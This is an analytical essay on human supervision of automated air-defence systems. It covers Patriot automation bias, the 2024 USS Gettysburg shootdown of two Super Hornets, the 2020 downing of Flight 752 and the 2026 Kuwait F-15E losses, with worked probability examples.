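Drzymala and colleagues asked the Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias ranked second from last, at 3.0. Most soldiers said they would not simply accept the computer's firing recommendation, because their training had heavily stressed the danger of doing so.

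That may mean the retraining had worked. It may also mean that soldiers do not notice their own bias, as one would expect if the bias consists of failing to check. The specialist warrant officers were more concerned about the bias than other soldiers, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. Several interviewees connected the two problems, and their account seems plausible. An operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the radar has little reason to doubt what it shows, so warnings against overtrust are of little use unless operators understand the system.

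### When wrong recommendations are rare

When wrong engagement recommendations are rare, even a good supervisor will stop more right ones than wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and that the supervisor stops 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. This supervisor is fairly good at telling the difference, but would still stop about 62 right recommendations for every wrong one.

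Out of 100,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and the supervisor stops 80 of them. The other 99,900 are right, and the supervisor stops 4,995 of those. So 80 of the 5,075 stops, or about 1.6 percent, are correct.

The supervisor has still cut the number of wrongful shots from 100 to 20. The price is about 62 correct engagements stopped for every wrong one. If each stop is final, the veto reduces the total harm only if a wrongful shot does more than 62 times as much harm as letting a threat through. The result changes greatly with the error rate, even though the supervisor's skill stays the same:

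| Wrong recommendations | Share of stops that are correct | Right engagements stopped for each wrong one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 62 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 6 |
| 2 in 11, as in the 2003 war | 78% | 0.3 |

A veto that would have been very useful in 2003 could therefore be very harmful in a war with heavy missile attacks and few mistaken tracks. The 2003 rate comes from only 11 engagements, but the rows differ so much that the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate.

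The ratio in the first row also depends on what happens after the operator stops an engagement. If the operator pauses, checks again and releases nine out of ten of the correct engagements in time, the ratio falls from 62 to about six. That is realistic for a slow aircraft far away, but much less so for a ballistic missile, where the pause may use up all the available time.

With only 1.6 percent of stops correct, there is an even chance that an operator will be wrong the first 44 times they overrule the computer. An operator with that record could sensibly decide to stop overruling it. This habit looks like complacency, although the operator has learned it from accurate feedback.

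Telling crews to be more suspicious does not solve this. Under the standard statistical model of detection, a supervisor with the same ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones could stop 95 percent of the wrong ones only by also stopping about 20 percent of the right ones. Less than half a percent of stops would then be correct. Even catching every wrong recommendation, with false stops still at 5 percent, would raise the share of correct stops only from 1.6 to 2 percent. Reducing false stops helps far more, but for half of all stops to be correct, the supervisor could stop only about one right recommendation in 1,250.

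Training is unlikely to make a person that accurate in every case, but crews can learn which cases need more care. Suppose that 90 percent of the errors occur in a recognisable 5 percent of cases, such as a lone track on a route that returning jets use. A supervisor who scrutinises only those cases, with the same skill as before, stops 72 of the 100 wrong recommendations and about 246 right ones. This prevents almost as many wrongful shots as scrutinising every case, with a twentieth of the false stops. Hawley and colleagues wanted to teach operators to vary their trust with the situation in this way, but were not sure that even well-prepared operators could do it. Such training requires the army to find out where its system fails and tell the crews.

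The low error rate also makes exercises hard to design. At the real rate, a trainee might work through hundreds of engagements without seeing a wrong recommendation. Trainers have to add more errors, but a crew that sees one in every fifth engagement may learn to expect that many. Exercises should therefore include long runs in which the computer is right, and instructors should count both the wrong recommendations a crew accepts and the correct ones it stops. False stops are rarer, so measuring them takes a lot of data. To be 95 percent confident that a crew wrongly stops fewer than one correct engagement in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 correct recommendations in a row without a false stop.

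### Hawley's doubt and the organisations that seem to refute it

Hawley came to doubt that better training would be enough. In 2017 he wrote that expecting reliable supervision of a complex automated system was in many respects unreasonable, and that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for such a job. He places Patriot on a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation is not reliable enough to be left alone and people are not good enough at watching it. He considers automation necessary against saturation attacks, but thinks mistakes like those of 2003 will always be possible.

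General research on vigilance supports this conclusion better than Patriot's history does. The Army never gave Patriot crews the long training and tenure that Hawley's team recommended, so their failures are evidence only about crews with eight or nine months' preparation. The vigilance research concerns a limit that more classroom training would not obviously remove.

High-reliability organisations, as the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them, count against Hawley's doubt because they perform dangerous work with very few accidents. The researchers' examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. One air traffic manager told Hawley's team that 99.9 percent reliability would not be good enough, because it would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

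Weick and Sutcliffe attribute the record of these organisations to five habits. Their staff treat near misses as signs that something is wrong, distrust simple explanations, and pay close attention to front-line work. They also train to recover from errors, and let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank.

Some of this would have addressed known failures in 2003, when Patriot sites saw false tracks but did not warn one another. A unit that investigated every near miss could have warned the others before anyone died. Hawley recommends the approach, but wrote in 2017 that Patriot units did not meet the standard.

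The comparison has limits, however. An air traffic controller directs aircraft throughout a shift and soon sees the results, whereas a Patriot operator may wait months for one real decision and so gets much less practice at the task itself. Weick and Sutcliffe also chose organisations that already had good records, which makes it hard to know how much the five habits contributed. Several of these organisations had to build cultures that conflicted with those of the larger bodies they belonged to. An army that reassigns its operators every few years would find that difficult to allow.

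Simulators can make up for some of the missing practice. Israeli Patriot crews trained on them between courses, took regular hands-on examinations, and came off alert duty automatically if they failed. The American air traffic academy used simulations with about two instructors for each student.

But instructors can simulate only the faults they know about or can imagine. Hawley adds that routine sessions do not always build the skills needed in extreme situations, where people have to intervene. An exercise of a few hours also does not test whether an operator would notice the same problem near the end of a 24-hour duty period.

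The human-factors researcher Schraagen is more optimistic than Hawley about control in general. In *Bounded Autonomy*, he argues that meaningful human control is possible because every autonomous weapon works within limits that people have set. On that view, control depends more on whoever set the limits than on how a tired person performs at the last moment. That person still needs to understand the system well enough to choose the right limits, and the soldiers interviewed in 2019 thought this knowledge was the most important.

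Training therefore seems able to teach a crew how its system fails, how to set it up and how to judge a doubtful track once alerted to it. It is much less likely to teach the crew to watch a reliable machine for 12 hours and notice an error that nothing has flagged. Armies would do better to shorten the watches and have the system alert the crew whenever a track falls into a category it often gets wrong.

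A fair test of Hawley's doubt would compare crews trained for nine months with crews trained for 30. Both would work full-length watches in a simulator that rarely made wrong recommendations, and evaluators would count both the wrong engagements each crew stopped and the right ones it blocked. If the crews with more training did no better, further spending on training would be hard to justify, and the Army would have to find other safeguards.

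## The USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two airmen ejected, and the second missed by about 100 feet. The cruiser's watch team had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and did not know that some of the equipment that should have identified the jets as friendly was faulty.

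Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the investigation, and the Navy released his 152-page report in December 2025 with names, punishments and many of the conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times used it to publish the fullest public timeline. Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser whose captain decided to fire, but this time the crew's equipment gave them incomplete information.

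### The hours before the shots

The Gettysburg had deployed with the carrier USS Harry S. Truman as the strike group's air and missile defence commander, according to DVIDS's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). The group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there for about a year.

At about 17:00 Greenwich time on 21 December, the group launched its first strikes on Yemen. The ship responsible for air defence had not helped plan them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that members of the ship's watch team did not understand when the jets would leave, when they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but it did not reach every unit.

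From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the group lost Link 16, the data link over which American ships and aircraft share tracks and report their own positions. Meanwhile, the Houthis struck back sooner than expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, so the original schedule no longer reliably showed which friendly jets were in the air. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment had surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

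As the jets headed back to the carrier, several problems coincided:

- The watch changed in the cruiser's combat information center, the control room from which the crew fights the ship. The new team did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning.
- The cruiser's helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the main air-search radar. They restored it only shortly before firing.
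- The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that might have filled the gap, had trouble with its own radar.
- Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". Observers on board believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and the watch team concluded that the tracks were cruise missiles.

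### Two missiles and no order to stop

The cruiser fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26. The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw a missile leave the ship and assumed it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the engagement told investigators that there was no warning before the shot, according to Business Insider.

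The second crew saw the first jet explode and another missile coming. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot switched on the afterburners and told his colleague to wait "one more second" before ejecting. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them after its motor burned out. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

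Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. The Associated Press reported that the ship had stopped it, while The Washington Times (2025) reported that it had deactivated before impact. The aircrew said it ran out of fuel, missed and exploded in the water. If the cruiser's crew did abort the missile, they recognised the error in time to save one of the two jets; otherwise, the second jet's crew survived through their own flying and luck.

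Other people in the strike group had begun to notice the mistake at 23:25. The group's lawyer saw that what the system had shown as a cruise missile had "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser's crew either ignored the calls to cease fire or did not hear them. For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement.

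That delay was a serious failure, but both missiles had left the cruiser within about a minute, so an order in the third or fourth minute would have saved neither jet. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. To do that, he would have had to learn of the error and get an order to the cruiser's control room in roughly that first minute. The continued silence was more dangerous for the third jet, which the cruiser was still treating as a target.

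### What a missing signal is worth

The cruiser's identification equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Its IFF display sometimes showed old replies or failed to show replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode. The system also sometimes failed to match replies with the tracks that ships share over their radar network. The Link 16 data link had also become "noticeably degraded". Intermittent faults like these can be more dangerous than a complete failure, because operators have little reason to doubt a display that usually works, or to look elsewhere.

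The investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, a form of automation bias.

A missing friendly signal is strong evidence of a threat only if friendly aircraft nearly always produce one. Let *s* be the share of friendly jets that show no signal. Since an enemy missile never shows one, silence multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 1/*s*. Suppose, with invented figures, that before anyone checks for a signal, a track near the carrier is nine times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. The chance that a silent track is a missile is then:

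| State of the equipment | Friendly jets showing no signal on each system | IFF silent | IFF and Link 16 both silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working well | 2% | 85% | 99.6% |
| Failing half the time | 50% | 18% | 31% |

The last column assumes that the two systems fail independently. If one fault can hide both signals, the second silence adds much less.

A crew that believes its equipment is working well would therefore be almost certain that a silent track was a missile, when it was more likely to be a friendly jet. Studying the screen more carefully would not correct this, because the crew's mistake is about how well the equipment works. On the Gettysburg, the belief that all the jets had landed made matters worse, because it ruled out the main innocent explanation for an unknown track before anyone considered the missing signals.

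Ten months earlier, on 27 February 2024, the German frigate Hessen had also fired at a friendly aircraft in the Red Sea. Newly arrived in the area, it launched two SM-2 missiles, the type the Gettysburg later used, at an American MQ-9 drone. Both missed. The drone's transponder was off, according to *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024), so even a perfect IFF system on the frigate would have received no reply.

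The Germans did seek a second source of information by asking nearby allies about the drone before the frigate fired. That was the right precaution, but it works only if the people asked know about the aircraft and answer in time. Business Insider reports that a fault in the frigate's radar kept the missiles from reaching the drone. That fault, rather than good supervision, saved the drone after the failure to share information.

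The Gettysburg's crew had more information. According to The Washington Times, the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. They concluded that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. But that information was spread among people on different ships and aircraft, so the captain might not have known the jets were friendly unless somebody told him.

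### Seven days out of 45

People are more likely to pass on such information if they have worked together. The Gettysburg operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. During the deployment, the cruiser and the carrier were apart for nearly 60 percent of their time under way, and the cruiser had returned to the Red Sea only three days before it fired at the jets.

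The problem began before the strike group sailed, when the Navy cut the whole group's planned exercise from ten days to two because it was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. A strike group official told the investigators that two days had been too short for the crews to learn from working together. When a procedure failed, they had to move on to the next item without time to try another.

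U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes: too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly, and repeatedly if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. It is useful when one person knows something the captain does not, but protects much less when the whole team shares a false belief, as this team apparently did about its IFF.

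The command's summary does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but the same article describes malfunctions in the cruiser's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. Those faults probably mattered a great deal, because a working IFF system would have given the new watch team a direct reason to doubt that the jets were missiles.

Poor modernisation work on the Gettysburg may have contributed to the shootdown, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Navy officials later said that the IFF software problem also affected other types of ship. American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg was the first cruiser to emerge from a long modernisation programme. GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2024), published in the month of the shootdown, criticised the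 programme's planning and quality control.

### Whether the captain's accountability matched his control

The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team was unable to help him regain it. They concluded that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown.

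Several circumstances count in Hodges's favour. He did not write the software, cancel most of the group exercise or send his ship away from the carrier. Commanders had changed the jets' tasks despite his concern. The Navy knew early in the deployment that the cruiser's system for working with other units suffered from "significant degradation", so he was not solely responsible for dealing with it. His crew had also been fighting off real missiles that night. Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide, as Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the shootdown, and a captain who waited too long could have lost a ship.

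The investigators' best argument is that Hodges could have understood and reduced two of the problems, the faulty equipment and the inexperience of the watch team. A captain can make sure, without new software, that each new watch hears about a faulty IFF system and that someone asks the carrier whether any jets are still out. Hodges could also have required a second source of identification before his crew fired at an unknown track near the carrier. He had commanded the ship since February 2023 and had led the crew's preparation for the deployment.

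He therefore had real power to prevent the shot, but much less over the quality of the information he based it on. It is fair to hold him responsible for the decision and for what his own watch team did not know. Those who sent the group into combat with little joint training and known equipment faults should answer for the rest. One of them, the fleet commander Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted this, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to more questioning and better support for the group.

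Outsiders cannot tell whether the consequences were shared out in the same way. Several news reports say that the Navy "relieved" Hodges in January 2025, a word the Navy uses for both dismissals and ordinary handovers. The Navy's notice described a change-of-command ceremony in which his successor relieved him. The Washington Times described his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour and noted that the published report did not say whether the Navy had removed him for cause. The Navy's statement on the handover did not mention the shootdown, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). By contrast, when the Truman collided with a merchant ship two months after the shootdown, the Navy openly said it had removed the carrier's captain because it had lost confidence in him.

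A senior official told reporters that the Navy had held people accountable but said, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to know who had been held accountable for the Truman group's losses. The secrecy also harmed the Navy internally. Airmen's accounts reached social media, and the investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no accountability and no action to prevent another shootdown.

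### The remedies and their effect

More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the recent fighting, which exposed several software problems, including one that affected how Aegis worked with IFF across the fleet. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, and officials said the software repairs were still under way.

The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare, and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to work lessons from accidents into future training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending his report to dozens of units and commands. Better software should make missing signals rarer, and training could teach crews what to do when a signal is missing, but neither would give a cruiser more time with its strike group. The official who described the new office told reporters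 that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong. He also said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

In late 2026 there was still little evidence of the remedies' effect. *USS Gettysburg Returns to Naval Station Norfolk from U.S. Southern Command Missions* (U.S. 2nd Fleet, 2026) reports that the ship completed another five-month deployment in March. Southern Command covers Latin America and the Caribbean, so the deployment was a poor test of whether the crew could identify friendly jets during a missile attack. In August, Military Times (2026) linked the strain of the war with Iran to the older problem of heavy demand for ships reducing the time for training and maintenance. If that continues, other cruisers could join their groups as poorly prepared as the Gettysburg was.

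In October, the Navy reported its highest number of the most serious aircraft and ship accidents in ten years (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). That total covers so many kinds of accident that one can learn almost nothing from it about the changes to Aegis or to the training of its crews.

A few years without a friendly shootdown would not prove that the changes had worked, either. If the risk is one such shootdown for every 30 ships sent into this kind of fighting, there is about a 36 percent chance that the next 30 ships would have none, even if the Navy had changed nothing. The Navy could learn more by tracking how often its ships still lose IFF or Link 16, and how often the next watch takes over without being told of the loss.

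## A missile crew in Tehran, 2020, and a fighter pilot over Kuwait, 2026

The captain of the Gettysburg had a control room full of people to advise him. The Iranian missile operator who shot down an airliner near Tehran in January 2020 had far less help, as did the Kuwaiti fighter pilot who apparently shot down three American jets in March 2026. Nobody has shown that a machine recommended firing in either case, so the two incidents suggest that leaving the decision to a human is not enough to prevent mistaken attacks.

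### Flight 752

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran's main international airport at 06:12 on 8 January 2020 with 176 people on board. Four hours earlier, Iran had fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied forces, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterattack, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular military, had moved mobile missile units to positions around the capital. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars, short-range missiles and a crew of three or four.

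Iran's accident investigators issued their final report in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) followed in June, written by a forensic team that used public evidence and classified intelligence. The Iranian investigators had access but worked within the government whose forces had fired. The Canadians never examined the crash site, the missile crew or the vehicle's recorders. They nevertheless found no reason to doubt the times in Iran's reports:

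| Time | Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | 0 | The operator detects the aircraft and begins to assess it |
| 06:14:19 | 23 | By Iran's account, he tries to report it to a coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | 43 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | 60 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | 73 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | 267 | The aircraft hits the ground, killing everyone on board |

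A Tor's navigation system must be aligned with north, or the screen shows every object in the wrong direction. This one was misaligned by 107 degrees according to the initial Iranian report that Binnie (2020) described, and by 105 according to the final one. World of Aviation reported that the unit showed the aircraft heading north-east, at 56 degrees, when it was flying north-west, at 309. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from the direction of Iraq, and the operator took it for a cruise missile.

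The misalignment affected only direction. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the error should not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or climb, so the operator may have had grounds for doubt. But the team did not know how accurately this Tor displayed height. The vehicle also had a camera that might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. It may have had an IFF system, although Russian sets can query on a radio band that civil transponders do not answer. Iran has not said whether the operator tried either.

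### An unanswered call

Iran's procedures required the operator to verify the target with the coordination centre and get permission to fire. According to the Iranian investigators, his message never reached the centre, and he fired 20 seconds later without a reply. Speaking for Canada's Transportation Safety Board in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called this account plausible but noted that Iran had provided no evidence for it. The forensic team could not confirm that the operator had tried to call, but it found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he lacked permission.

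The head of the Guards' aerospace force, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the published times, the operator had 43 seconds before launch and another 17 while the missile flew, when he could probably still have stopped it by cutting its guidance. He may have believed he had only ten seconds left. A minute is enough time to notice that an aircraft is climbing, if the display shows it, but very little time to find out whose aircraft it is when nobody answers.

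Under the rules as Iran described them, the operator was not allowed to fire if his request for approval went unanswered, much as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. But he could evidently fire the Tor anyway. The requirement was only an instruction, and he disregarded it when he thought an attack was coming.

Crews commonly fire two missiles in quick succession and then check the result. This operator appears to have fired one, seen that the target was still flying, and fired again 13 seconds after the first explosion. He therefore had a second chance to decide whether to fire, but he was still using the same misaligned radar and had no new information about what the target was.

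### What each report leaves unproved

The two reports differ most on whether commanders could have caught the error beforehand. The Iranian investigators wrote that the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54, lost its alignment, and kept it on standby until 06:07. No airliner left the airport between 05:39 and 06:12, so on this account Flight 752 was the first departure the misaligned radar could have shown.

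The Canadian government's team thought it unlikely that a crew on the highest level of alert would have left its radar off for more than an hour. A Tor also does not normally need realigning after a move of 100 metres. The team judged that the unit had probably been operating throughout, while four airliners took off on similar paths. If so, its commanders very likely had several chances to notice that its tracks were in the wrong place.

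It is unclear why the operator did not fire at the earlier airliners. Headquarters may have told him that they were civilian, in which case the human check worked until the link failed. Or Iran's account of the standby may be true, and he never saw them. The vehicle's recorders might show which explanation is right, but Iran has not released them. The Canadian team based its "very likely" judgment partly on normal military practice and partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

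The link's failure is also unexplained. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or an overloaded network. Neither Tehran's military prosecutor nor the Canadian team found evidence of jamming, and the team considered overload more likely. An overload should have affected other missile units too, but Iran has not said that it did.

Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their scope, apart from the operator's errors, so they did not explain how he had been trained, who supervised him or what the rest of his crew were doing. Hajizadeh blamed "the hasty decision of one person". The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that this person may have been an instructor on the Tor, which would make inexperience with the equipment a poor explanation for the decision.

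Canada was not neutral, since 55 of its citizens had died and it was seeking reparations. In a preface, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau attributed the disaster to "recklessness, incompetence, and wanton disregard for human life", which is harsher than the team's language. The team conceded points in Iran's favour, including that it had found no evidence of a deliberate attack on an airliner. It could not tell whether the failures were limited to one unit or common across Iran's air defences.

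### Closing the airspace

Before the missile attack, Iran's military had rated the risk of mistaking an airliner for an enemy as "very high" along the Iraqi border and "high" on four western airways, but "low" for departures from Tehran. Controllers cleared the western airways at about 05:15. Around Tehran, the only precaution was to require military approval before each departing flight started its engines.

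According to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), the Air Defense Coordination Center had cleared Flight 752 to leave. One part of Iran's air defences had approved a flight that another part shot down minutes after take-off. Iran's investigators wrote that a military-run centre had the flight's details and civil radar data, but nobody has shown that any of this information reached the Tor.

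No American attack came that morning, so any target the Tor fired at would have been the wrong one. Approving flights one by one protects them only if every missile crew is told about them. Training and software can reduce the chance that a crew misidentifies each flight, but closing the airspace protects airliners even if the crew's radar is misaligned and its radio is dead, because there are none in the air to misidentify.

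Closing the airport at 02:00 would have caused modest disruption. Eight airliners left between Iran's missile attack and Flight 752, so the closure would have delayed nine departures and diverted some arrivals. A government planning a surprise attack has a reason to keep its airspace open beforehand, because closing it might warn the enemy, but that reason no longer applied once Iran had launched its missiles.

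States still rarely take this step. Fox and Van Themsche quoted the Dutch Safety Board's warning that states with an armed conflict on their territory do not restrict their airspace on their own initiative. The Board had investigated the 2014 shootdown of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. Airlines can stay away only if they know about the danger. At 03:40 the American aviation regulator barred American carriers from Tehran's airspace, but Ukraine International was not on its distribution list. Iran issued no warning until after the crash, yet its investigators suggested that the airline should have been following events on social media.

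### Three jets over Kuwait

Closing airspace to airliners does not protect military aircraft that have to fly in the battle. At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three U.S. F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. The first official statement, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Central Command did not specify whether the missiles had come from the ground or from another aircraft.

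Many people assumed the fire had come from the ground. ThePrint noted that a Patriot was initially suspected, and 19FortyFive speculated about inexperienced Kuwaiti operators or a communications fault. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible and presented the incident as a warning about AI in weapons, but acknowledged a report attributing it to a fighter jet.

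Two days earlier, on 3 March, people familiar with the matter had said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible* (Rogoway, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account in which three people who knew of the initial reports said that one Hornet had fired three missiles and brought down all three US F-15s while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

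The damage fits this account. One F-15E fell with its tail fins missing, and every crew member survived, which suggests small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. An unverified video appears to show the Hornet close to one of the jets. But *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026), written in or after mid-June, still described the single-Hornet account as uncorroborated. That account is more likely than a Patriot strike, but nobody has established it publicly.

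The Iranian pilots mentioned in Binnie's title, who were disguised for an interview on state television, said their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They placed the raid on the second day of the war, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third, so the interview alone is not enough evidence for their claim.

Both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior*, but neither appears to have published findings by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, updated after September, lists the jets based on Central Command's March statement. On 4 December, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another American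 aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The command has not explained that error either.

### How a pilot could make the same mistake three times

A fighter pilot is supposed to query an unknown aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly reply comes back, fly close enough to look at it. Kuwait's Hornets carry the equipment for the query. But Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* notes that a pilot can also fire a Sidewinder, a short-range missile, using only its heat seeker, which cannot distinguish friend from enemy. The article's hypothesis is that the Kuwaiti pilot was aiming at drones and the missiles homed in on the nearer jets.

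If the Kuwaiti pilot used his radar, his aircraft would have displayed a "SHOOT" cue. A former Hornet pilot told Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, that the cue appears when the missile can reach the target. It does not indicate whether the target is hostile, so it is not a recommendation in the way a Patriot's queue of threats is. The former pilot thought a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti to the wrong aircraft, and that the Kuwaiti then saw what he expected to see, but found even this hard to believe. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) raised the possibility that the Kuwaiti pilot had acted deliberately.

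Newdick considered it highly improbable that a pilot would misidentify three aircraft in a row at close range, which would be right if the three judgements were independent. With an illustrative chance of one in 100 for each mistake, the chance of all three would be one in a million. But a pilot who has decided that a group of jets is Iranian will probably apply that belief to every jet in it, so the chance of three mistakes could be nearly as high as the chance of one. The Tehran operator's second missile also followed from his first error.

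A close look does not guarantee a correct identification either. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, then shot them down, killing 26 people.

### Errors with and without a machine's recommendation

Comparing these cases with earlier ones shows how often people make the wrong identification themselves:

| Case | What the machine indicated | Who called the target hostile | Where contradicting information was |
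|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A steadily climbing aircraft | The crew | On the ship's own consoles |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The software, and then the crew | With others who had a wider air picture |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | An unknown track | The watch team | Elsewhere in the strike group |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft in the wrong direction | The operator | With civil and military air traffic controllers |
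| Kuwait, 2026 | Not known | Probably the pilot | Possibly in the jets' transponder replies and appearance |

The software supplied the false hostile label only in the Tornado case, so removing automated recommendations would not eliminate this kind of error. Five shootdowns are too few to show whether people or machines make it more often.

In at least four of the cases, better information was available nearby than the shooter used. A Tor normally has a vehicle commander as well as an operator, but anyone else in the Tehran vehicle was relying on the same misaligned radar. The operator needed a source independent of that radar, such as a list of that morning's departures or a headquarters that could see the airliner on civil radar.

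### Whether more automation would have helped

Software could have caught the misalignment easily. If a radar's picture is rotated by an angle θ, an aircraft at distance *d* appears away from its true position by

2 × *d* × sin(θ/2).

At 105 degrees this is about 1.6 times the distance, so an airliner 10 kilometres away would appear about 16 kilometres from its true position. Any automatic comparison with civil radar would have exposed such an error. Most airliners also broadcast their own position, so a receiver in the vehicle could have made the comparison without a link to headquarters. An enemy could fake such a broadcast, so the crew should treat a match as a reason to check again, not as proof that the target is an airliner.

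Without knowing the software's rules, we cannot say that automatic firing would have done better than the operator. Software that gave most weight to the direction of approach would have made the same mistake faster, while software that gave more weight to speed and climb might have rejected the target.

Connecting the crew more closely to a network could also expose it to more false alarms. Hajizadeh said that Iran's integrated air defence system had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and had warned all units. If he was right, the network had been spreading false alarms, and these had already primed the operator to see a cruise missile by the time the airliner took off.

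A physical lock that prevented launch until headquarters approved would have stopped both missiles. It would also leave the unit unable to defend anything when the link failed, which is most likely during a real attack. Suppose that *a* is the chance that an unverified track is a real threat, *W* the number of people who die if it is an airliner, and *M* the number who die if a real missile gets through. Even if firing always works, it saves lives on average only if

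*a* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

With 176 people on the airliner and, say, 20 at the missile's target, the operator would have had to be about 90 percent sure that he was seeing a missile to justify firing. He was beside an open airport and had no way to check, so he had little basis for such confidence. A lock is therefore easier to justify near an airport than at a remote base, where few airliners pass.

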